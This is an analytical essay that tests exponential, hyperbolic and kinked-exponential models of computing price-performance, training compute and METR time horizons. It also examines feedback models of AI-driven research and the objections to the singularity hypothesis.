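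Nearly all of the fall in the cost of computing came after the Second World War. In a statistical test, a break in the trend at 1944 fitted best, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well. Before 1945 the cost fell by about 0.6% a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. The best machines of that period were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five.

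Progress did not accelerate steadily after the break either. The table shows Nordhaus's rates as doubling times, alongside those that Kurzweil's formula implies for the middle of each period.

| Period | Doubling time in Nordhaus's data (years) | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 to 1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955 to 1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965 to 1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975 to 1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
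| 1985 to 1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995 to 2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A smooth superexponential curve does not capture the long slowdown up to 1985 or the burst that followed. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. It is probably real, because it also appears in a separate dataset that Sandberg and Bostrom analysed in 2008. AI Impacts reports that growth in that dataset was slower in the 1970s and 1980s and then recovered.

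Forecasts that extended each decade's growth rate into the next would have been a little too high in four cases out of five, according to Nordhaus's figures. In the fifth, from 1985 to 1995, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nearly 200. This is inconsistent with the LessWrong contributor's claim that exponential forecasts made at any time in the past century would have been too low after a decade.

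The break in Nordhaus's data falls at about 1944, when the main measure changes from how fast a machine could add to a broader mix of abilities. Nordhaus checked whether this change mattered by comparing the two measures for machines from 1900 to 1978. They grew at nearly the same pace, so the change of measure cannot account for much of the break.

Errors in the early data are a bigger worry. Estimates for the same early machine differ by a factor of up to three. Nordhaus found almost no growth in price-performance before the 1940s, but according to AI Impacts, another version of the record shows it growing tenfold every 20 years in that period, or doubling about every six years. Such slow but steady growth looks much more like the start of a hyperbola than a flat line does.

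The studies are also less independent than they seem, because both Koh and Magee's calculation data and Nordhaus's original dataset came largely from a compilation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The three interpretations (a constant exponential, a hyperbola and a break in the 1940s) therefore rely largely on data from the same early machines.

### One technology after another

Jim Gray's *What Next?* (1999) divides the same history into three periods of exponential growth. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with the first transistor-based electronics, and every year from 1985 with large integrated circuits.

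Many writers describe each technology as an S-curve. It improves slowly while engineers learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, by which time a successor has taken over. Growth across a chain of S-curves does not have to accelerate. If each technology brought a 1,000-fold gain over 20 years, performance would double about every two years for as long as new technologies kept arriving.

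The chain accelerates only if later technologies improve faster than earlier ones. Suppose the first 1,000-fold gain takes 20 years, the next 10 and the next 5. The points where one technology replaces another then lie exactly on a hyperbola, with B equal to 0.1 and a singularity 40 years after the start. A forecaster who extrapolates that hyperbola must assume that the next technology exists and will again take half as long to deliver a 1,000-fold gain.

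There have been few changes in technology from which to judge that. Nordhaus lists only seven stages of computing, from calculation by hand to the microprocessor, and some of them overlapped. A fit to dozens of record-setting machines can look precise even when most of the evidence for acceleration comes from a handful of these changes. Nagy and colleagues' model allows for correlated errors, which corrects for some of this, but perhaps not all, since the effects of a new technology can last for decades.

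*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) disputes that the overall record is made up of S-curves. It argues that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term, and that apparent S-curves are short stretches of noisy data. It gives the example of using light to print patterns on chips, where performance seemed to level off, but only temporarily. If this is right, the overall record is a series of straight lines on a logarithmic plot, as Gray drew it, and growth speeds up when people move to a technology that improves faster.

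People can also easily see breaks that are not there. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". To avoid this, they estimated the date of their kink from the data. They also declined to interpret the kink as a technological revolution.

The end of growth in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, is an undisputed break in the trend. Clock speeds rose from a few million cycles per second in the early 1980s to a few billion in the early 2000s. For most of that time, smaller transistors needed less power, so designers could run them faster without overheating the chip. Then current began to leak through the smallest transistors, and the power savings shrank.

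The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) reports that until about 2004, computers became over 50% faster each year, or about 100 times faster in ten years, at running programs as a single sequence of instructions. Growth slowed markedly afterwards, because the power needed for faster clocks would have cost more than it was worth.

Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that Kurzweil's 2005 book used an industry roadmap to project clock speeds to 2016, and that actual speeds fell well short of the projection.

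Computations per dollar kept growing because designers used their extra transistors to add processor cores, which work in parallel. GPUs take this approach much further, but extra cores only speed up programs that can be split into many pieces. The trend therefore breaks in 2004 if a chart shows the speed of a single sequence of instructions, but continues if it shows all the operations a chip can do.

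### The evidence from 2013 to 2021

Koh and Magee's database dates from 2006, Nordhaus's data end in the same year, and Kurzweil fitted twentieth-century data. Data from later years were not used to fit these curves and can therefore test them.

Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series on calculations per dollar to 2014. AI Impacts estimated that calculations per dollar had doubled about every 1.6 years since 1940 and every 1.2 years since 2000, which is some evidence that growth accelerated. But the extended series covers only ordinary processors, and it appears to fall sharply in its last few years.

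Storage did worse. Hard disks had been getting exponentially cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and were still fairly flat in 2014. Growth in the capacity of computer memory chips had slowed earlier, without a similar disaster. Capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

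Kurzweil's formula implies that the price-performance of computing should have risen about 290-fold from 2013 to 2021. Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs implies a gain of about tenfold for FP32 arithmetic. That measure leaves out tensor cores and lower-precision number formats, which are the kind of new technology that has kept the long trend going. Counting them raises the gain to roughly 80-fold, still less than a third of what the formula implies.

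An 80-fold gain in eight years is a doubling every 1.3 years. In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time from 1995 to 2006 was 1.1 years. So even by the most generous measure, price-performance grew no faster from 2013 to 2021 than in the decade around 2000. On the narrower FP32 measure, it grew at less than half the earlier pace. A hyperbola or a double exponential fitted to the century predicts faster growth in the later period. A piecewise exponential does not, because its growth rate is constant after the kink.

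One slow decade cannot rule out long-run acceleration, since the slowest decade after the war came immediately before the fastest. But it is evidence against using a hyperbola or a double exponential to forecast ten years ahead or less. Growth in training compute sped up sharply after 2010, but most of that growth came from larger budgets and longer runs, which neither Kurzweil's chart nor Koh and Magee's six series measure.

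## Statistical tests of exponential against hyperbolic curves on recent data

If the price-performance of chips doubles every 2.5 years, about the pace that Epoch AI found for 470 GPUs, its exponential growth rate is ln 2/2.5, or 0.277 a year. A hyperbola's growth rate is 1/(B(T − t)), where T is the year it becomes infinite. With B = 0.1 and T = 2053, that rate is 0.278 a year in 2017. If the two curves are set equal in 2017, they therefore also have practically the same slope that year.

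| Year | Exponential (2017 = 1) | Hyperbola (2017 = 1) | Hyperbola divided by exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.330 | 0.349 | 1.06 |
| 2021 | 3.03 | 3.25 | 1.07 |
| 2025 | 9.19 | 12.3 | 1.34 |
| 2035 | 147 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 2045 | 2,350 | 3.4 million | 1,450 |
| 2053 | 21,600 | Infinite | Infinite |

Between 2013 and 2021 the exponential and hyperbolic curves differ by at most about 7%, even though the hyperbola's doubling time falls from 2.7 years to 2.1. Chips released in the same year differ in value for money by much more.

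Adding chips to the dataset makes the two curves easier to distinguish, but only slowly. Adjusting the exponential's level and slope to match the hyperbola reduces the typical gap between them to under 2%. With N chips, the hyperbola's better fit lowers its BIC by about N × (gap/scatter)², but its extra parameter raises the BIC by ln N. If the scatter is such that a typical chip lies a factor of 1.5 above or below the trend, it would take roughly 4,000 chips for the hyperbola to have the better score more often than not. With a 16-year record, about 150 would be enough, because the gap grows roughly with the square of the record's length.

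Eight years are enough to rule out a hyperbola that bends sharply. With B = 0.5 and the same slope in 2017, the singularity would come in 2024, and the curve would be two-thirds above the exponential by 2021. Data from 2013 to 2021 can therefore establish the growth rate of those years and exclude a singularity soon afterwards, but they could barely distinguish an exponential from a hyperbola whose singularity is three decades away.

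The same B would have been far easier to notice in training compute. A hyperbola with B = 0.1 that matched the 2017 growth rate of training compute, about 4.1x per year, would have become infinite in 2024.

### Training compute from 2010 to 2024

In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI compared an exponential, a hyperbola, an exponential with a kink, and an exponential that could also jump at the kink. It fitted each curve to data on 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, and to several smaller groups. To see how much the results depended on individual models, Epoch AI repeated every fit on 1,000 resamples, each drawn at random from the original list so that some models appeared several times and others not at all.

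The table gives the BIC of each curve. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Models | Exponential | Hyperbola | Kink | Kink and jump | Resamples favouring the hyperbola over the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1351.9 | 1354.5 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 | 24% |
| Frontier models | 239.3 | 276.1 | 201.4 | 195.1 | 0% |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 222.4 | 261.6 | 201.5 | 203.2 | 0% |
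| Language models since June 2017 | 682.7 | 693.3 | 693.2 | 694.8 | 0% |
| Ten largest language models at each date | 151.2 | 169.9 | 136.3 | 135.7 | 0% |

For notable models, the hyperbola fitted slightly better than the exponential, but not by enough to justify its extra parameter. If growth were exponential, an improvement that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Epoch AI also used ten-fold cross-validation, which fits each curve to nine tenths of the models, measures the error on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been held out once. The mean squared error was 3.24 for the hyperbola and 3.27 for the exponential. These errors appear to be in powers of ten. If so, a typical model lies a factor of about 60 from the trend line, and that much scatter would help explain why Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

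Frontier models lie closer to their trend, and the hyperbola did far worse than the exponential on them, mainly because it can only speed up and cannot follow the slowdown around 2018. The preference for a break does not depend on defining the frontier as ten models, since Epoch AI found it in every resample with frontiers of five to twenty models.

The hyperbola's 37-point deficit is oddly large, though. A hyperbola turns into an exponential as B approaches zero, so if B could take any value, the hyperbola should never fit noticeably worse. It should lose only the penalty for one extra parameter, which is 5.8 points even with all 333 models. The larger deficit means that the fitted hyperbola could not get close enough to an exponential, either because of its formula or because the fitting routine stopped too early. The result is strong evidence against a hyperbola that bends sharply, but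 it does not exclude one with a small B and a distant singularity.

Ten-fold cross-validation is also a fairly easy test, because most held-out models fall between models used in the fit, and forecasting is harder. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, those rates give about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated that model's training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The frontier exponential was therefore more than five times too high, and a hyperbola with the same growth rate in 2020 would have been even higher.

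### METR's time horizons and a fitting error

Time horizons measure what AI models can do, not what went into them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures task difficulty, not how long GPT-5 can work, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

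*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better than either.

The LessWrong contributor who argued for a hyperbola used data up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the formula

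H = C/(T − t)^q

where H is the time horizon and q is the same as 1/B. With q = 2, the total squared error was about 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. The implied singularity came in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3.

The contributor fitted the two curves on different scales and also compared their errors on the ordinary scale, which was used to fit the hyperbola. On that scale, predicting one hour when the actual horizon is two hours adds 3,600 times as much squared error as predicting one minute when it is two minutes, so the comparison depended almost entirely on the few most recent models.

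The contributor who found the mistake refitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, which reduced its error from 1.29 to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. With both curves fitted to logarithms, the hyperbola's error was about 6.9, again much higher than the exponential's.

In the original post, the hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose, up to q = 40, but its author did not go above 3 because exponents in physics are usually small and because a larger q put the singularity too long after models could do month-long tasks. A q of 40 means a B of 0.025, which is nearly an exponential. At the growth rate of the refitted exponential, which doubled every 4.5 months, such a hyperbola would reach its singularity more than twenty years later. Even on the scale that favoured the hyperbola, then, it fitted the data better as it approached an exponential, and the early dates came from the limit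 on q.

### Testing curves on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test for this purpose. It fitted eight curves to the earliest models in each dataset, used them to predict later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main score was the average prediction error over the following six months. Fitting every bump in the old data does not improve this score, so the test needs no separate penalty for extra parameters.

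The study covered four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress from 2023 onwards clearly accelerated rather than following a single straight line. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

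WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of setting. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

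Epoch AI found that, on any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines, and that removing a single model could change the ranking. The two lines also rely on hindsight, because a forecaster in 2023 would not have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models. They describe the change of 2024 well but don't help predict when the next one will come.

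The study's "hyperbolic" curve is also not quite the usual one. For time horizons, Epoch AI fitted

ln H = a + b/(t₀ − t)

whereas an ordinary hyperbola has ln H = constant − (1/B) ln(T − t). With the ordinary curve, ln H rises by the same amount each time the remaining time halves. With Epoch AI's, each of these rises is twice the one before, so the curve shoots up much more violently. None of the eight curves is an ordinary hyperbola on this measure. The study is good evidence that progress accelerated, but it does not directly test the kind of hyperbola that people have fitted to population or computing power.

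### Why one change of slope can look hyperbolic

Suppose time horizons double every seven months until the start of 2024 and every four months from then on. Measured over the previous two years, the doubling time will be 7 months at the start of 2024, 5.9 in the middle of the year, 5.1 at the start of 2025, 4.5 in the middle and 4 at the start of 2026. These figures appear to decline steadily, and a straight line from the first to the last reaches zero 32 months after the last, as it would under hyperbolic growth, even though the actual doubling time has been constant since the start of 2024.

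Real estimates looked much like this in August 2025, when ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. If it kept falling by 50 days a year, it would reach zero in early 2028. But a single change in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, would fit these three numbers equally well.

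BIC can make the confusion worse in small datasets. It penalizes the kinked curve for its one extra parameter by ln N, or 2.7 points with 15 models, so the hyperbola can score better even when the kink is real.

Later data can help distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. A straight line through these two doubling times, each placed at the middle of its period, reaches zero around 2029. It gives a doubling time of about 2.5 months for early 2023, or growth of roughly 28 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 was 4.4 times a year, and at most 11.8. Growth in training compute sped up around 2010 but did not keep accelerating as a hyperbola would require.

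### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons have become harder to measure, which limits how much another year of fast progress helps in choosing between the curves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

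METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

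The time a task takes a human is uncertain, but this affects the height of the curve more than its shape. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole curve moves up on a logarithmic plot and its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

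A deeper problem is that tasks that take humans ten times as long are not always harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

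A model improving at a constant rate would pass quickly through the easy stretch and then seem to slow down. The best models had left that stretch by about the end of 2024, but horizons grew faster in 2025 than before. If Fithian is right, the 2025 acceleration was probably real, and the raw horizons may understate it.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. Growth in capability can therefore be exponential on one scale and hyperbolic on another, and neither scale is obviously the right one. FLOP doesn't have this problem, because every operation is the same size.

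One proposed variant of the time horizon shows how easily this can happen. It replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the success rate of METR's human testers, so a model's horizon is the task length up to which it is more reliable than they are. If success (measured as log-odds) falls in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, with intercept α and slope β for the model and α_h and β_h for humans, the two lines cross where

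log(task length) = (α − α_h)/(β − β_h)

The ordinary 50% horizon, by contrast, depends only on α/β. As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator of the new horizon goes to zero, so the horizon goes to infinity even without a dramatic change in the model. A statistical comparison favoured a hyperbola for the new horizon and an exponential for the ordinary one, but the result depended heavily on which early models it included.

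At its release, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, on the new measure. The estimate falls to 36 minutes if better-motivated testers would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. Models can catch up with people, so the horizon can become infinite, but this results from how it is defined and not from runaway growth.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that extrapolated METR horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 and 41 times as long as the real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October 2026. Four months are too short to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that benchmark trends hold for ordinary work.

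The best recent evidence for continuing acceleration comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The published measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

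This would be the second increase in pace within about two years, after the one that came with reasoning models, which makes a one-off kink a less plausible explanation. But two growth rates do not determine a curve, and a kink in October 2025, which implies no singularity, still fits them. A hyperbola fits them too, with a singularity around August 2027 if the average growth rate doubled between the two periods, January 2027 if it tripled, and mid-2030 if it rose by a factor of 1.3.

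Anthropic's growth rate has doubled once, and the timing of any further doublings would be more informative. Each doubling of the rate would take half as long as the one before if the curve is a hyperbola, and equally long if it is a double exponential. If the curve is an exponential with a single kink, the rate would not double again.

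## What would cause hyperbolic growth and what would end it

Extrapolating a hyperbolic trend makes sense only if whatever caused it is still operating. The usual explanation for hyperbolic growth is a feedback loop in which research improves technology, better technology raises output, and higher output supports more research. The loop speeds up only if the extra research made possible by each improvement more than offsets the added difficulty of finding the next one.

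### How the loop determines B

The economist Michael Kremer used such a loop in 1993 to explain the long history of population growth. In its simplest form, each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone else can copy it. Technology A then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population P:

dA/dt = gPA

Here g is a constant. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which increased the population rather than making people richer. If P stays proportional to A as a result, dA/dt is proportional to A², which is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, recounts Kremer's finding that population growth rates over the past million years had been roughly proportional to population.

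Charles Jones proposed a less explosive model in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as technology improves. Even exponential growth then requires a growing number of researchers.

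AI could provide that supply. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A be their computational efficiency. A fixed stock of chips, C, can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with B = λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies useful research effort by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. The values below are only illustrations.

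| λ | β | B | Change in growth rate per doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Rises 15% | Hyperbolic |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | None | Exponential |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | Falls 13% | Slower than exponential |

If efficiency initially grew at a rate that would double it in a year, the loop in the first row would reach its singularity after about seven years. In the last row, efficiency would eventually grow in proportion to the fifth power of time.

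### How fast ideas get harder to find

The history of Moore's law gives a rough value for β relative to λ. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the same percentage improvement in semiconductors took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Over the same period, chips improved by a factor of about three million, assuming one doubling every two years.

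In Jones's model, growth stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Since L rose 18-fold and A rose 3,000,000-fold, 18^λ = 3,000,000^β, and β/λ is ln 18/ln 3,000,000, or about 0.19. Ideas became harder to find, but slowly compared with the improvement in chips. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, so that L rose in proportion to A, B would have been about 0.8λ, well above zero.

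Instead, companies and governments increased research by about 7% a year, and growth stayed exponential. If λ is 1, holding research constant would have cut the growth rate by about three quarters with every thousandfold improvement in chips.

Thorstad uses the eighteen-fold fall as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. Thorstad argues that difficulty is a property of the problem, so replacing human researchers with AI will not remove it. That is true, but the self-improvement loop can still accelerate if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. The Moore's law figures suggest this is possible for chips.

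They are much weaker evidence about other technologies. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Nobody has measured β well for AI algorithms, and doing so would be hard because estimates of algorithmic progress are disputed. The calculation for chips also counts labour as the only input to research, although progress in chips needs factories that cost billions of dollars and take years to build.

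### The loop was mostly open from 2013 to 2021

During those years people did nearly all the research on chips and algorithms, so an improvement in either added very little to research effort. A small extension of Jones's model shows how much automation would have been necessary. Let H be human research effort and ρ the weight of AI in research as a whole:

L = H^(1−ρ) (CA)^ρ

With H and C fixed, B becomes ρλ − β. The loop is hyperbolic only if ρ is greater than β/λ. That ratio is 0.19 for chips, and it would be 0.5 if ideas get harder to find half as fast as research effort grows. When ρ is close to zero, B is negative, and only outside growth in people, chips and money can keep the trend exponential.

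There were a few early exceptions. The Google experiment that trained 12,800 small networks was an automated search for better designs, and a similar search produced EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's comparison with AlexNet. But EfficientNet-b0 classified images and could not search for its own successor, so the gain did not feed back into further research.

Money could also have closed the feedback loop, since impressive results encouraged companies to pay for larger training runs. Budgets grew quickly, but the money came mainly from investors and from businesses such as advertising and cloud computing, not from what the AI models produced. An accelerating loop should also have made training compute grow faster as models improved, but its growth among frontier models slowed around 2018. The condition for hyperbolic growth was therefore probably not met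 in this period, and the exponential trends depended on outside resources that were also growing exponentially.

### Has AI closed the loop since then?

AI systems now do a large share of the programming at the companies that develop them. These companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps build its own successors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it found that AI was automating some components of the work.

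凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) quotes a passage from the report in which AI agents write most of Google's production code and fix bugs, but people must still review each change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

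Google's leaders sounded more excited. In the same week Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, said in a discussion of Argon that it was starting on the self-improvement loop. The researcher leading this work on Gemini wrote that post-training teams, which handle the later stages of training, had gone from requesting chips to requesting time on Argon. On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

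These statements are less contradictory than they seem, because AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole process much if people spend most of their time waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. The situation may also have changed in the six weeks between the report and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and executives have reasons to describe their own tools favourably, so the report is the better evidence for the period it covers.

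Google is releasing models faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored only one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the firm's Intelligence Index, although it cost about 17% less per task. Carbon had scored nine points above Argon three weeks earlier. This is quick progress overall, but the number of releases is clearly a poor measure of it.

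METR made the strongest measurement in its assessment of Anthropic, which found that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. AI assistance and more computation are both plausible causes, since Anthropic's spending on computation has been growing fourfold a year.

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, that would not show that B is positive. A tool that permanently doubles the speed of research raises the constant k in the growth equation but does not change B. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a tenfold speed-up, which would produce ten years of ordinary progress each year without changing the shape of the curve. For growth to be hyperbolic, the speed-up has to keep increasing as the systems improve.

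Most of the researchers the company Gladstone AI interviewed for an October 2026 report expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months, according to 凤凰网. Many of them worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They evidently did not think recursive self-improvement in the strong sense had already begun, and their view fits the evidence better than the claim that it is well under way.

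### The time each round takes

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help to build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time, which must shrink towards zero for a singularity to occur.

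If A improves continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, it becomes infinite at time 1. If each generation instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four generations. This is double exponential growth, so A never becomes infinite.

If growth happens in separate steps, it can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many steps fit into that time. They fit if each step takes half as long as the one before, since 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 2, but not if the steps take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, since that sum grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little, because even adding the same amount at every step would lead to a singularity if the steps became short quickly enough.

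The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. If AIs do the research that keeps Moore's law going, and run on the chips they improve, each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of research. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes half a year, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

If, however, no round can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but each later one takes a full month. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. They then keep doubling every month, which is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. In this example, growth stops accelerating once computers have sped up by about the same factor as the time per round can fall. That factor is 24 if rounds shorten from two years to a month, and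 about 700 if they shorten to a day.

The paper predicts such floors because some parts of AI development are hard to speed up. Designing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and developing a better way to pretrain a model (the first and largest stage of training) takes months. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software contributes only a small part of the system's capability, so the gains would soon run out if nothing else improved.

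Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, whereas a singularity requires them to get shorter. Developers also improve models in rounds after pretraining, and those rounds may be getting shorter. Companies do not publish their generation times, and the paper suggests that governments could require them to. Generation times would be more informative than release dates, because a company can release several models from one generation.

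If there is a floor on the generation time, growth most likely begins as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, and then settles into a faster exponential. Later it levels off as it approaches some ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the accelerating phase well, but the singularity date it predicts would still be wrong.

A shrinking doubling time is not enough to tell whether a singularity is coming either. If each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays constant. Even if monthly growth rates went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the curve would be roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which never becomes infinite.

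### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad also argues that hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. A hyperbola with B of about 0.8 fits these figures, and by the time intelligence has grown a thousandfold, it is doubling in about a day. Developers would have to complete a new generation every day, or get several doublings at once from a generation that took longer.

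Defenders of hyperbolic models can answer that a hyperbola only has to fit for several orders of magnitude before it fails, just as an exponential fits the early growth of bacteria. This answers the objection that infinite growth is impossible, but it does not provide the evidence Thorstad asks for that rapid growth would continue over those orders of magnitude.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* largely concedes this point, because whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole course. Measurements over a limited range can show that growth is accelerating there, but inferring a singularity from them requires an assumption about the rest of the curve. Thorstad similarly criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued from the difference between Alan Turing and an average person that small gains in design ability have large effects. Turing, however, worked at the beginning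 of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

Bottlenecks are a more practical problem. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the research process without limit and the remaining tenth takes as long as ever, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The equation for partly automated research above assumes instead that enough AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. If tasks substitute for one another easily, automating part of research could be enough for hyperbolic growth, but if each task is indispensable, even 90% automation gives only a one-time boost.

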